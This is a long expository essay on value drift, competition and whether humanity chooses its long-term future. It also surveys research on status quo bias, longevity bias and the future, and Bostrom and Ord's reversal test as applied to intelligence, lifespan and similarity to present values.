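By the end of 2025, AI researchers were debating a bolder claim, that competition would preserve recognisable values as well as variety. The argument is that competition produced human values. Groups whose members cooperate beat groups whose members don't, and kindness, loyalty and a sense of justice help people cooperate and punish cheats. Competing AIs would face similar problems and might arrive at similar solutions.

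One good reply is that cooperation among AIs need not include humans, just as human cooperation has done little for most other animals. Another is that people value friendship that would outlast its usefulness, whereas competition rewards friendship only for its usefulness. Humans may form such lasting friendships because they can't work out in every case whether betrayal would benefit them, so they rely on firm habits of loyalty. Minds that could work this out, or that didn't need trust because they could read one another's thoughts, might cooperate very well without those habits. So competition may well preserve cooperative behaviour, but it can't be relied on to preserve the loyalty people care about.

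Hanson's own values are open to a similar challenge. He prizes truth-seeking, and he expects that future cultures under harsher pressure will probably discard it. If he wants to save it anyway, he wants an exception to selection. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* points out that this wish to protect cherished values from selection is part of what he thinks is killing the culture. His love of innovation and growth also took its present form during the centuries that he regards as drift. He could reply that he doesn't need to trust these values, because cultures that last will own the future whatever he thinks of them, but that prediction gives nobody a reason to be pleased about the outcome.

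### Pace and size

According to Lantz, Aaronson explained why he would accept slow change by telling Hanson that he has little in common with himself at the age of two, but identifies with that child through all the selves in between. People who care about which values we end up with reply that many small changes can produce the same result as one large change. Hanson replied instead that AI will also change continuously, with each version much like the last, so continuity cannot be what separates AIs from human descendants.

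The process view offers a better reason to go slowly. If it takes three generations to learn how a norm works out, a society that replaces its norms every ten years learns almost nothing about any of them. The speed of change therefore matters relative to the time a test takes. A society of digital minds that went through a generation in a week might change its norms very fast and still test them. But even a slow change may be as untested as a sudden one if the whole world makes it together, leaving no group for comparison.

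The size of a change is a separate matter from how it comes about. Hanson observed that in many disputes about change, some people look at the next small step and like it, or don't mind it enough to resist, while others imagine the steps continuing until the result is alarming. For example, letting doctors correct an obvious genetic defect seems harmless, but a world where parents edit children mainly for their careers does not. Both reactions can be reasonable, because the best level of something is seldom exactly the present level, though people tend to think it is close.

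Hanson wants a high standard of argument from anyone who predicts a large, harmful change. They should explain why locally good choices would add up to something bad, for instance because people are short-sighted or can't coordinate. They should also draw on theories from several fields and ask what might stop the trend, since large changes meet obstacles that small ones don't. For example, a programmer can easily alter a few lines of software, but may have to start from scratch to alter it greatly. Hanson thinks it is often better to identify warning signs and prepare to act on them than to take drastic measures at once.

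His own warning about drift partly meets this standard. He explains how good local choices could produce a bad overall result, because no one can test a norm alone, and falling births are the sort of warning sign he recommends watching. His forecast of collapse meets the standard less well, since it extends present trends for a century or two, which is the kind of projection he tells others to distrust.

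### Whether anyone has ever chosen the future

The complaint that nobody chose the crews' way of life assumes that people sometimes do choose. Ben Garfinkel, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that any generation has. Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming should replace foraging, states grow more complex or slavery become common. He thinks no generation really gets to choose as long as there is strong competition or a lot of random drift. It is therefore unclear to him what people fear when they say that AI could make humanity lose control of its future.

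He suggests three clearer fears: individuals might have unusually little influence over their own lives, future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world, or humanity might miss a rare chance to take control for the first time. Only the last fits the crews, who live as they like and are content. The complaint against their world is then that someone could have chosen a better one. But as Garfinkel notes, a missed chance is bad only if the people who missed it would have chosen well.

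Garfinkel also gives drift a smaller role in history than Hanson does. To a large extent, people's values changed after their technology and economy did. For example, people did not take up farming because they had come to favour hierarchy or slavery. He estimates that average societies in 10,000 BC and AD 1000 would have differed less than half as much without technological and economic change. This view fits what Hanson said in 2023 about foragers and farmers better than what he says now about activists. But Garfinkel adds that drift might matter more if selection became much weaker, and Hanson believes it has.

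In a paper written at the Center for the Governance of AI, Assadi asks what it would take for people to choose their future. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen beforehand. He defines it by people's earlier preferences because competition also changes what people want, so those who live with the result will probably approve of it. An evolutionary future need not be bad. Assadi thinks people could avoid one only if at least one of three conditions were met.

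- A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants.
- Separate powers could coordinate strongly enough to do the same without a government over them.
- Defence could become so much easier than attack that each society could ignore what its rivals did.

People can sometimes coordinate without a government, at least on a small scale. In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi describes a Turkish fishing village, studied by the economist Elinor Ostrom, that had too many boats for its fish. The fishermen divided the water into numbered zones, and each moved to the next zone every day. Anyone who cheated would be fishing in somebody else's zone, and that person had good reason to complain.

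An evolutionary future is unavoidable if all three conditions fail, so its probability is at least the probability that they all fail. If each condition has a 30% chance of coming about, given that the others haven't, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. To get that minimum below 1%, each condition would need a chance of about 78%, or one of them would have to be 99% certain. Assadi doesn't endorse particular numbers, but he argues that people need to be very confident about at least one of the conditions before they can be confident that humanity will choose its future.

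Assadi fears that competition will decide the future, while Hanson fears that it has stopped doing so. They could both be right at different times. Assadi discusses Hanson's idea that the present is a "dreamtime", a brief period in which wealth grows faster than population, so people can keep habits that don't help them survive. If growth slows and population catches up, the old competitive pressures will return.

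### Waiting until people can judge

A commenter replying online to Hanson's conversation with Grace proposed putting off large changes in values until people can judge which directions are good. The commenter agrees with Hanson that values could drift without limit even if AI did exactly what its makers wanted, and that arguments have little influence on where values go. But they hope that philosophy, helped by better technology for thinking, will eventually let people judge a change in values before living through it. Giving up on this within the next ten years seems rash when civilisation may last another billion.

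When Grace asked Hanson about delay, he replied, by Lantz's account, that it was unlikely to make a difference in the long run. He has a more serious objection to a related proposal, the "long reflection", in which humanity would make itself safe and then spend a very long time working out what to do before doing anything irreversible. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes his fear of "a very real possibility that this regime could continue forever". The post agrees that it sounds rather dystopian, but prefers it to severe value drift or destruction by AI.

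The length of the delay matters much less than the chance that it never ends. A pause of a thousand years uses up one-millionth of a billion-year future. If a permanent pause is worth nothing, a 1% chance that the pause becomes permanent reduces the expected value of that future by 1%, which is ten thousand times as much. On these figures, waiting is worthwhile if it would make the future just over 1% better on average. Someone who thinks, like Yudkowsky, that most unguided futures are nearly worthless will readily expect waiting to help that much. Hanson will not, because he believes that people learn mostly by doing.

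A delay would also need something like the world government that Hanson feared in 2023, and on his later account that would make drift worse. A world under one authority would have little variety and no rivals, so its norms could drift freely during the delay, and the people who finally judged might have very different values from those who began it. Assadi mentions a possible solution, in which AI systems with fixed goals preserve a record of what people valued, and people reset the systems if they stray. But Hanson told Mowshowitz that creatures whose values could never change would be greatly impoverished and less able to grow into anything interesting. Supporters of a delay would need a way to keep values steady enough to judge by, without making them so rigid that nobody could act on what they had learned.

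## What studies show about why people resist change

The fear-of-change argument depends on the psychological claim that people would dislike a world like the crews' mainly because it is different. No study described here tests that claim directly, but psychologists and economists have measured how strongly people favour what they already have and what they look for when they imagine their society changing.

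### How strongly people favour the current option

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave questionnaires to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard, most of them first-year MBA students. In one question, students chose among four investments for money inherited from a great-uncle. Other students read a version in which the great-uncle had already put much of the money into one of the four, and switching would cost almost nothing. Students chose most of the options in the study more often when they were the current one, even though the options were otherwise the same.

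Across six such questions the results roughly fitted two equations:

share choosing an option when it is current = 0.17 + 0.83N

share choosing it when a different option is current = 0.83N

Here N is the share who choose the option when neither option is labeled as current. We would expect these figures if about one student in six chose whichever option was current and the rest ignored the label. If two options would otherwise tie, the current one gets about 59% and the other about 41%.

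A bias of that size can decide a close vote, but it can't explain why nearly everyone would reject a change. Suppose 95% of people would vote to keep families instead of switching to crews. By the first equation, 94% would choose families even if neither arrangement were already in place, since (0.95 − 0.17) ÷ 0.83 = 0.94.

The bias may be much larger outside the classroom. *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) describes a comparison from American car insurance. Drivers in Pennsylvania started with a full right to sue and could give it up for a lower premium, and 75% kept it. Drivers in New Jersey had to pay extra for the full right, and 20% did. If drivers in the two states wanted the same things, about 55% took whatever they started with. Even with a bias that strong, 89% in the example above would still choose families on the merits. This calculation makes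 the large assumption that a bias measured in insurance choices carries over to how people raise children.

Another of the 1988 questions comes closer to measuring how far people will move from the status quo. Students played a water commissioner dividing a scarce supply between a town and its farmers. Those who read that the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000 acre-feet gave it 153,000 on average, and those who read 300,000 gave it 200,000. Both groups made large changes, but the starting point still shifted their answers by about a quarter of the gap between the two starting points.

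The original study did not pay students for good choices, and many of its groups were small. Xiao and colleagues calculate that it had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it reported. They asked 311 Americans recruited online two of the original questions. A year later, they asked another 316 the same two questions and two more. They used Cohen's h, on which 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, to measure how much more popular an option was as the current choice than as an alternative. In the second round, h was at least 0.46 for dividing a road-safety budget, between 0.27 and 0.75 for choosing a college job, and between 0.16 and 0.47 for investing. The original effect mostly did not appear for the colour of a new car.

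Colour may be the exception because the buyer can change it with one word to the dealer and knows exactly what will arrive. Someone considering a new job, however, may think of moving house and losing friends, even if the question doesn't mention either. Some of the apparent bias could therefore be caution about switching costs and surprises. Xiao and colleagues doubt that caution explains all of it, because the 1988 questions ruled out switching costs and gave no more information about the current option than about the others.

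Samuelson and Zeckhauser also describe a small West German town that had to move because of a lignite mine. Planners offered scores of layouts, and the residents chose one remarkably like the winding streets they were leaving. Samuelson and Zeckhauser treat this as bias, since the old layout was probably inefficient. Quigley would more likely say the residents were attached to their streets, and Nebel has argued that such preferences can be rational. An experiment can show that people prefer the current option without showing whether a shared history is one of that option's merits.

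### Liking things because they are old

The psychologists Scott Eidelman, Jennifer Pattershall and Christian Crandall suspected that people also use age as a rough sign of quality. Their University of Arkansas paper *Longer is Better?* describes five experiments that varied only how long something had supposedly existed. People thought better of a degree requirement and of acupuncture when they believed these were older. That could be sensible, since a treatment may have lasted for centuries because it works.

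So the researchers next tested things whose age should matter less. People found a painting more pleasing, and an oak tree more beautiful, when they thought it was older. In the last experiment, everyone tasted the same chocolate. Half believed the brand had been on sale for three years and half for 73, and the second group rated the chocolate higher. When asked why, they mentioned taste, texture and smell, but nobody mentioned the brand's age.

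This is the best evidence here for something like Hanson's suspicion, because it shows people favouring the established thing without knowing it. It doesn't show that age would outweigh a real difference in quality. Not everyone shares the bias, either. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) reports two studies in which people who resist change rated old or common things more highly, while people who accept change rated them lower. Blanchar and Eidelman, in *Implications of Longevity Bias for Explaining, Evaluating, and Responding to Social Inequality*, found that people with a stronger bias were also more inclined to see social inequality as legitimate. That is a problem for anyone who agrees with Cohen that injustices have no claim to be kept, because the bias makes old injustices harder to recognise.

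### What people look for in a changed society

*Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013) comes closer to measuring judgements about civilisation than the research on preferences for old chocolate does. In its eight studies, people imagined their society in 2050 after a particular change. Depending on the study, climate change had been limited, abortion laws had been relaxed, marijuana had been legalised or a religious group had gained power. Participants rated how that society would differ from the present one and said what they would do now to bring the change about or prevent it.

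The ratings covered several kinds of difference:

- dysfunction, such as crime, poverty and disease
- development, such as science, education and community groups
- people's character, including their warmth, morality and competence
- people's values, such as respect for tradition, equality, freedom or ambition

People supported a change if they thought it would make others kinder and more honest. This expected benevolence, which combines warmth and morality, was the only consistent predictor of their present attitudes. People who expected the change to reduce crime and poverty were also somewhat more supportive, but this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for benevolence.

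In *What About The Future Matters?*, Hanson called the result "pretty sad". He wrote that future people will care about a great deal besides being nice, and may regret that their ancestors didn't. His explanation is that people use the distant future mainly to show their associates that they support good behaviour. He was also unhappy with the statistics and hoped that better studies would find something else. His caution is reasonable, since the eight studies had 595 participants in total, or about 74 each.

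If the finding holds, it doesn't fit the fear-of-change argument very well. People who mainly disliked difference should have minded a loss of tradition at least as much as a loss of kindness. But expected changes in respect for tradition, self-discipline and obedience predicted attitudes in only half of the studies, and the overall effect disappeared once the researchers allowed for other values. The story of the crews may also alarm people because a world where a sister means no more than a former neighbour sounds cold, which has little to do with novelty. A reader who learned that the crews were unusually kind to one another might object much less.

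The study's design can't establish that people's pictures of the future cause their attitudes. Someone who already favours legal marijuana may imagine a kinder society in 2050 for that reason. The study could also have missed a general dislike of strangeness, because Bain and colleagues asked about particular kinds of difference rather than how different the whole society would feel, and because a country with legal marijuana in 2050 is not very strange.

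The importance of benevolence may also depend on the country. In *Examining How Projections About the Future of Society...*, Milfont, Bain and colleagues (2014) gave the climate scenario to 162 Brazilian students and 180 other Brazilians, all of whom accepted that humans were changing the climate. Benevolence had no clear effect of its own in either group. Students were more willing to act if they expected people to become more competent, and the other group if they expected society to become more developed. These effects were small, and expectations about society or character explained at most 6% of the variation in what people intended to do. Milfont and colleagues suggest that people in a developing country may see development as the more urgent need.

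One recent experiment with 250 people gives more support to Hanson. Simić, Sacchi and Perugini (2025) found that believing one's nation will stay much the same reduced prejudice against outsiders by making people less anxious about the nation's future. This happened only among people who identified more strongly with their nation. The amount of change people expect therefore seems to affect how anxious they are. But someone who pictures a nation that has changed a lot may also picture one that has got worse, so the anxiety could still be about decline rather than change itself.

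Polls about AI have the same weakness. Most adults tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, but a person might say so because they want the same outcome to come later, or because they don't want it at all. Aaronson's worry about abrupt change and Grace's worry about a worthless future could lead to the same answer.

### Expecting to change, and caring about later generations

People also seem to expect little change in themselves. In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. People reported that their values, personalities and tastes had changed more in the past ten years than people ten years younger expected theirs to change in the next ten. The psychologists called this the "end of history illusion". Someone who thinks their values are settled will imagine living through a change exactly as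 they are now, and may dread it more than someone who expects to adapt.

However, the comparison relies on memory, so if people exaggerate how much they have changed, the younger group's forecasts could be about right. It also covers only ten years of a person's life. People could be worse at predicting how values will change over twenty generations, or have no expectations about it at all.

A lack of enthusiasm for the far future doesn't have to come from fear, either. *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 5,095 Americans. In the first, 246 people chose between saving one person today for certain and a chance of saving ten people who would live 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 years from now. The chance ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. Someone who wanted only to save the most lives on average would choose the ten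 people whenever the chance was above 10%. Participants required a higher chance the further in the future the ten people would live.

Later experiments in the series suggested that people care less about the future because they doubt they can help it, not that they invent doubts to excuse caring less. That gives another explanation of why people neglect distant descendants. It isn't clear how much distance matters apart from doubt, because participants may not have believed the chances they read, such as a 90% chance of saving someone in 100,000 years, which nobody could really offer. The experiments also presented descendants only as lives to save, without any unfamiliar customs that participants might dislike.

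Such attitudes can change. *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion* (Law, Young and Syropoulos, 2025) reports three studies with 8,775 people in which interventions increased moral concern for future generations, including in zero-sum settings, where more for one group means less for another. It would be useful to know whether people would still feel that concern after reading a detailed description of those future generations.

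### An experiment that would separate size from direction

Researchers could test whether people object to difference itself by varying the size and direction of a change independently. They would first ask one group to rate many individual features of a society, without mentioning the future. Most people would probably rate less disease as good and more loneliness as bad, and be fairly indifferent to a ten-day week, round houses or a new alphabet.

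The researchers would then describe four possible futures for a second group. Two would have a few good features, and two would have a few bad ones. One future in each pair would also include twenty features that people had rated as neutral, to make the change much larger without making it better or worse. Each participant would read about one future and say whether they would vote to prevent it. The figures below are invented to illustrate possible answers.

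| Future | Opposed if only direction matters | Opposed if only size matters | Opposed if both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better, small change | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Better, large change | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Worse, small change | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Worse, large change | 80% | 70% | 80% |

In the last column, making the change larger raises opposition by 30 points, and making it worse raises opposition by 40. If overall opposition were near a third, about 700 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point effect of either kind.

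A size effect would still have more than one explanation. Twenty neutral features might replace twenty things people are attached to, so Quigley could predict the effect as easily as Hanson. The researchers could test this by telling half the participants that the old things would continue alongside the new ones. If the opposition then disappeared, people had been objecting to loss. The researchers could also vary whether the change took twenty years or three hundred, to see how much of the opposition is about pace.

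Even this experiment would be hard to apply to changes in final values, because neutral changes in what people love are harder to find than neutral alphabets. Twenty small oddities may also feel less strange than one large one, such as the end of privacy. Still, we would learn more about fear of change from a clear result for ordinary features than from another poll about AI.

### From the cause of a belief to its truth

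If the experiment showed that size alone produced a lot of opposition, whether the opponents were wrong would depend on how well their fear distinguishes bad futures from good ones. For example, if people fear 90% of bad futures and only 30% of good ones, their fear is a useful warning, but it gives no warning if they fear 90% of both.

The table shows the probability that a future is bad, given that people recoil from it. Each of the three right-hand columns assumes a different probability that the future is bad based on other evidence.

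| Share of good futures people recoil from | Other evidence says 10% | Other evidence says 50% | Other evidence says 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 75% | 96% |
| 80% | 11% | 53% | 91% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 90% |

Someone in the middle column who trusted the reaction, then learned that it is just as common for good futures as for bad ones, should go from 75% back to 50%, but no lower. Someone in the right-hand column should hardly move, because their belief never depended much on the reaction. Yudkowsky, for instance, fears unguided futures because of an argument about what minds without human goals would do, so anyone who wants to change his mind has to answer that argument, whatever he feels.

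Hanson considers fear of change unreliable because he thinks it would have led earlier generations to vote against most of what people now call progress. Those cases are evidence of false alarms, but the times the fear was right are harder to count, because the changes it prevented never happened. His later account of cultural drift also implies that the fear was right more often than he allowed in 2023. On that account, it would be a bad guide now only if modern changes do harm less often than older ones did.

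Fear can also lead people to the arguments they use to justify it. The people who tasted the chocolate sincerely cited its flavour, although its supposed age had affected their rating. After the 1988 experiments, most students readily accepted that the group had favoured current options, but they were slightly sceptical that they would do so themselves. So having reasons doesn't show that a person isn't just afraid of change. But other people can check an argument without sharing the fear that prompted it. Grace's objection to a world where a number grows and nobody experiences anything would apply equally if that world were old and familiar.

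People who accept change readily could provide a further check, because some of them rate things lower for being old. If they also reject the world with the growing number, fear of change is unlikely to be the reason. If they alone approve of the crews' world, that doesn't show it is good, since a taste for novelty can mislead people as easily as a fear of it.

If a million people object because they share a bias, their agreement provides little more evidence than a few objections would, just as comparing thermometers that have the same fault can't show that they're accurate. A majority against the crews would count for more if its members had reached their view in different ways. Some might have thought about loneliness, others might have lived in communes that raised children in groups, and others might have studied what happened to those children later.

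## The reversal test and what it can prove

A survey can show that people as a group favour the status quo, but not whether that preference explains a particular person's objection to a particular change. The philosophers Bostrom and Ord proposed a way to check in *The Reversal Test* (2006). They were writing about medical ethics, where nobody can calculate the long-term effects of a new technology, so people have to rely partly on intuition. They looked only at whether a change would have good consequences, and left open whether some moral rule might forbid it anyway.

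The test has four steps.

1. Someone proposes to raise or lower some quantity, and an objector thinks the overall consequences would be bad.
2. The objector considers moving the same quantity in the opposite direction.
3. If the objector thinks that would be bad too, they have to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it.
4. If they can't, other people have reason to suspect them of status quo bias.

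A local optimum is a level that is better than those just above and just below it. Bostrom and Ord argue that when a quantity could take a wide range of values, very few of them are local optima, so the present value is unlikely to be one by chance.

Suppose a dial runs from 0 to 100 and now stands at 50. The best setting is equally likely to be anywhere on the dial, and things get steadily worse the further the dial is from it. Turning the dial by 2 makes things worse in both directions only if the best setting lies between 49 and 51, which has a 2% chance. Turning it by 40 does so if the best setting lies between 30 and 70, which has a 40% chance. This is why, as Bostrom and Ord mention in a footnote, the test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, which would include a change to a world like the crews'.

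### Raising and lowering intelligence

Their main example is a safe, affordable genetic treatment that would make people more intelligent. Critics have predicted that cleverer people would get bored sooner, compete harder and invent worse weapons. Some add that nobody would gain if everyone improved, because the benefit of being clever comes from being cleverer than other people.

Few of these critics would support a safe treatment that made everyone slightly less intelligent. Yet if cleverer people would build more dangerous weapons, less clever people should build less dangerous ones, and if only relative intelligence matters, lowering everyone's would do no harm. So the critics seem to believe that, of all the possible levels of average human intelligence, the current one is about right. Bostrom and Ord consider four ways to defend such a belief. They accept that people can often defend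 similar beliefs about other quantities, but argue that none of the four defenses works for intelligence.

One reason to keep a human trait at its current level is that evolution may already have found the best one. This is a good argument for the ratio of heart size to body size, since people with a worse ratio would have left fewer descendants. It is weaker for intelligence, because nobody on the savanna had to read or concentrate on abstract material for hours. A bigger brain once used up scarce food and made birth more dangerous, but food is now plentiful and surgeons can perform caesareans. Some improvements may also have needed several mutations that never occurred together. And evolution favours whatever leaves the most descendants, which can include cruelty and cheating.

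Sometimes a better level isn't worth the disruption of moving to it. The United States might be right not to switch to the metric system, even though few people doubt that it is better than American units. Making everyone four inches taller would mean altering clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit. A cleverer population might need new school curricula and harder games, but schools often rewrite their curricula anyway, and people would make these adjustments once and keep the benefits permanently.

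An objector might instead admit that the present level probably isn't the best, but fear that a change could lead to something much worse. Bostrom and Ord reply that a change could also bring unexpected benefits, so uncertainty favours the present only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. They imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as clever as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour. Greater intelligence might also help people prevent pandemics and other disasters.

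Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, finds this example less convincing. He thinks the tribe would probably live longer with modern intelligence, but sees no good reason to think it would be happier, since people who live simply in pre-industrial groups seem at least as happy as people in industrial societies. His point is strong if only happiness matters, but the tribe would still gain a great deal if poetry and understanding are valuable for their own sake.

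The remaining answer comes from person-affecting ethics. The relevant version holds that people should aim to benefit those who already exist or who will exist whatever anyone decides. If so, there may be no moral reason to have cleverer children instead of other children. But most people think it would be wrong to deliberately select embryos with severe genetic disorders, and Bostrom and Ord suggest that whatever explains this may also favour selecting for higher intelligence. For example, people alive now would benefit if a younger generation cured more diseases. They concede that a very large enhancement might turn an adult into a different person, which could be bad for the original one. But children also change enormously as they grow up, and nobody thinks that is bad for them.

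### Poison in the water

Weighing these costs and risks still takes intuition, which may itself be biased. Bostrom and Ord therefore added a double reversal test, which they introduce with a story. A chemical that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. People take a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to make up for the damage. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. If people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than they were before the accident. Should they poison the water to keep their intelligence the same?

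Almost everyone would say no. Leaving the water alone has the same result as using the therapy in a world where nothing ever poisoned the water. Bostrom and Ord conclude that using the therapy would be good in that world too.

The same steps apply to any quantity that someone thinks should go neither up nor down. Suppose a natural cause is about to shift it. Would it be good to intervene to hold it steady? If so, then suppose the natural cause is about to fade. Would it be good to undo the intervention? If not, there is a strong initial case for intervening even if the natural cause had never appeared.

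The story separates two meanings of "the status quo", the present level and whatever happens if nobody interferes. People who take the therapy protect the present level, while those who later refuse the poison let it rise because they would have to act to stop it. The second decision also covers most of the earlier answers, because a population that becomes cleverer when the water clears faces the same risks and has to rewrite the same curricula as one that becomes cleverer through therapy alone.

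The philosopher Christian Weidemann objects that the double reversal test can confuse matters, because the practical question about many enhancements is whether their benefits outweigh the transition costs. The best reply is that the test's story includes the costs of adjusting to higher intelligence. But it obscures two other costs, because by the time the water is clean again, people have already paid for the therapy and would have to poison themselves to return to their earlier intelligence.

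Suppose life at the present level of intelligence is worth 100 and life at the higher level is worth 98. Adjusting to the higher level subtracts 1, and going back subtracts 5. Doing nothing then yields 97 and going back yields 95, so people would be right to leave the water alone, even though raising intelligence would have been a mistake. A fairer version would let people go back without any loss. Many might still choose to become cleverer, but that choice would be much less obvious than refusing to drink poison.

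### Who has to prove what

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of technology, thinks this approach puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. People who warned about global warming had to produce evidence that it was real, but here people who decline to prepare for a speculative future have to justify themselves. He compares this to creationists telling biologists to accept creationism as another unproven theory if they can't prove evolution absolutely. Clarke answers that creationists want the two theories treated equally and don't try to impose a burden on anyone. They also evade overwhelming evidence for evolution, whereas there doesn't seem to be comparable evidence that opposing enhancement is right.

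A simpler reply to Nordmann is that the burden falls only on people who claim both that more would be bad and that less would be bad. Someone who says "I don't know whether this would be good, and you haven't persuaded me" has made neither claim, so the test doesn't apply to them. This also helps with Nordmann's complaint that people must either believe in an ideal human nature or endorse enhancement. They don't have to do either, and people who do make both claims can still appeal to cost or risk.

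Nordmann's best objection is that the test treats a human being as a collection of separate quantities that someone could improve independently. *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023), a short bioethics essay, similarly argues that psychology, society and nature are so interconnected that people may miss the value of an old habit if they examine one variable at a time.

This weakens the argument from chance. Suppose a town's school closes at the same time as the shift ends at the factory where most parents work. Closing the school an hour earlier or later would leave either children or parents waiting. The present time is a local optimum because the town has fitted one timetable to the other, not by luck. Moving both by an hour might still be an improvement. In the same way, a society that has fitted its houses, inheritance laws and working hours to families could have good reasons against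 any small change in family life. These wouldn't be reasons against a complete switch to crews, which would change the houses and laws as well.

*Wisdom of the Established Pattern* also uses an evolutionary account much like Hanson's to argue that someone who can't explain why they prefer things as they are hasn't necessarily made a mistake. That is true, but an evolved wariness of change also protected customs that harmed people.

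Clarke argues that the test's wording should change and its burden should be clarified. The wording does demand too much when it requires objectors to explain "why our position cannot be improved through changes to this parameter". They have said only that two particular changes would be bad, and might think a much larger one would be good. It would be enough to ask them about changes of roughly the proposed size. If objectors can't meet the burden, others have grounds for suspicion, but this falls far short of proving that the change should go ahead.

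Clarke also thinks the original paper missed a way to meet the burden. Value conservatism is one possible answer, and *The Case Against Cognitive Enhancement*, a thesis written in response to the test, relies on another. It accepts that greater intelligence could benefit individuals, but argues that the rich would probably get more of it, which would be seriously unjust to people who couldn't afford it. Bostrom and Ord had discussed this worry, asking whether the world would be better if the wealthy suffered slight brain damage, and whether it would have been better if nobody had learned to read while only elites had access to education. Those are good questions for anyone who cares only about equality. But an objector can reply that brain damage would be bad for the rich, while enhancement would help them dominate everyone else. The test requires only an explanation of why both changes would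 be bad, and this reply provides one.

People can also be biased in favour of change. Hofmann (2019), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science*, argues that status quo bias is at best one of many influences on attitudes to new technology, and proposes a separate test for "progress bias", meaning unwarranted optimism about science and technology. The argument from chance also applies here. Someone who would welcome a change in either direction is claiming that the present level is worse than the levels on both sides of it, which is just as unlikely to be true by chance.

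### Lifespan, pace and control

The test works best on quantities that can go up or down, and some disputes about the long-term future concern such quantities, including lifespan. In *Beyond Therapy*, the US President's Council on Bioethics worried that very long lives might lose some of their worth, and wondered whether people were therefore already living too long. The council then said that it wouldn't favour shorter lives, although it didn't regard the present average as ideal either. Bostrom and Ord reply that if the council thinks a longer and a shorter maximum lifespan would both be worse, it should give a convincing argument for the present one.

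The crews live to 180, about 100 years longer than people in rich countries do now. An equal change in the other direction would give a lifespan of minus 20, so the opposite change has to be smaller. Someone who objects to 180 could consider 60 and 100 instead. If they would like to live to 100, they object to how far the change goes and probably aren't just attached to the present.

The reversal test is harder to apply to the pace of technical change. People who say that technology is changing too fast pass easily, because they would welcome a slower pace. But someone who wanted all change to stop would also pass, since they could say that every slower pace is better, down to zero. So the vote against progress that Hanson fears would pass the test if it were applied to pace. To detect a bias towards the present, voters would have to consider what progress changes, such as lifespan or how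 much energy people use.

Bostrom and Ord also apply the test to each generation's control over the next. Parents already influence their children's traits through their choice of partner, their diet in pregnancy and how they raise them. If more influence would be bad, would less be good? The philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement, seems to think it would, so his view may pass the test. Hanson opposes much tighter control over descendants but seems content with the influence parents have now, so he needs a reason for stopping there, and his fear of world government is one.

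### Similarity to present values

Many people who dislike strange futures worry about how similar future values will be to present ones. Bostrom and Ord don't apply their reversal test to this quantity, but extending their reasoning to it shows where the test stops working.

Imagine a scale on which 100 means that people have exactly today's values and 0 means that their values have nothing in common with today's. The crews might score 30. An objector dislikes the fall from 100 to 30, so the next step would be to consider a rise, but no values can be more like today's than today's are. The argument from chance does not apply either, because it requires a level that could have been anywhere, and this scale sets the present at 100 by definition.

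If the scale measures how closely a society matches one person's values, the present might score 80 because that person thinks society treats animals cruelly and cares too much about status. She would welcome some changes. The present would still score near the top for most people, since they learned most of their values from the society they live in.

In a footnote, Bostrom and Ord describe a similar case involving equality. If a person's welfare is exactly average, any change to it, up or down, makes society less equal. Equality is therefore at a local optimum with respect to that person's welfare, which Bostrom and Ord treat as a limit on the test. As with similarity, the optimum follows from how the quantity works rather than from luck.

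None of this clears the objector of bias, because people can describe any attachment to the present as a wish for similarity. A man who can't say why living to 80 is better than living to 70 or 90 could say that he values lifespans like today's. That would rank today's lifespan highest and let him avoid the test, but he still wouldn't have passed it.

A better approach is to divide values into parts that can each go up or down. For example, the crews care no more about a sister than about a former neighbour, so we can ask whether it would be better if people cared about their sisters more than they do now. Someone who says yes has a view about kinship that doesn't depend on what people feel today. Someone who thinks people now care about their sisters by exactly the right amount has to explain why their ideal matches their society. The obvious explanation is that they learned the ideal from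 that society, but this gives no reason to think the present amount is best.

The objector could go through privacy, music, respect for elders and other values in the same way. Suppose they think present society is within the best tenth of the range on each of six values. If the values were independent and their present levels were due to luck, the chance of all six being in the best tenth would be one in a million (0.1^6). The real chance is much higher, because values affect one another and societies have had time to adjust them. But anyone who would leave all six exactly as they are still needs a good explanation for why none of them should change.

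A different check needs no scale. The objector imagines that the crews' way of life is already in place and considers whether to vote to replace it with families and music. If they would vote to keep the crews, their original objection depended partly on which way of life they started with. The check is fair only if they vote according to their present values. A person raised among the crews would probably vote to keep them, but that would show only that upbringing shapes values.

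### What one person's answer shows

Nebel points out that failing the test is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a status quo bias. Failure is evidence of an irrational bias, but it can mislead. Besides costs and risks, he mentions the effort of making a fresh decision as often a good reason to keep things as they are. A cyclist may sensibly take the same route every day rather than work out the best one each time. Critics of status quo bias tend to dismiss other reasons as irrelevant, such as that something has lasted a long time or that people have already invested in it, though Cohen's defenders would dispute part of that list.

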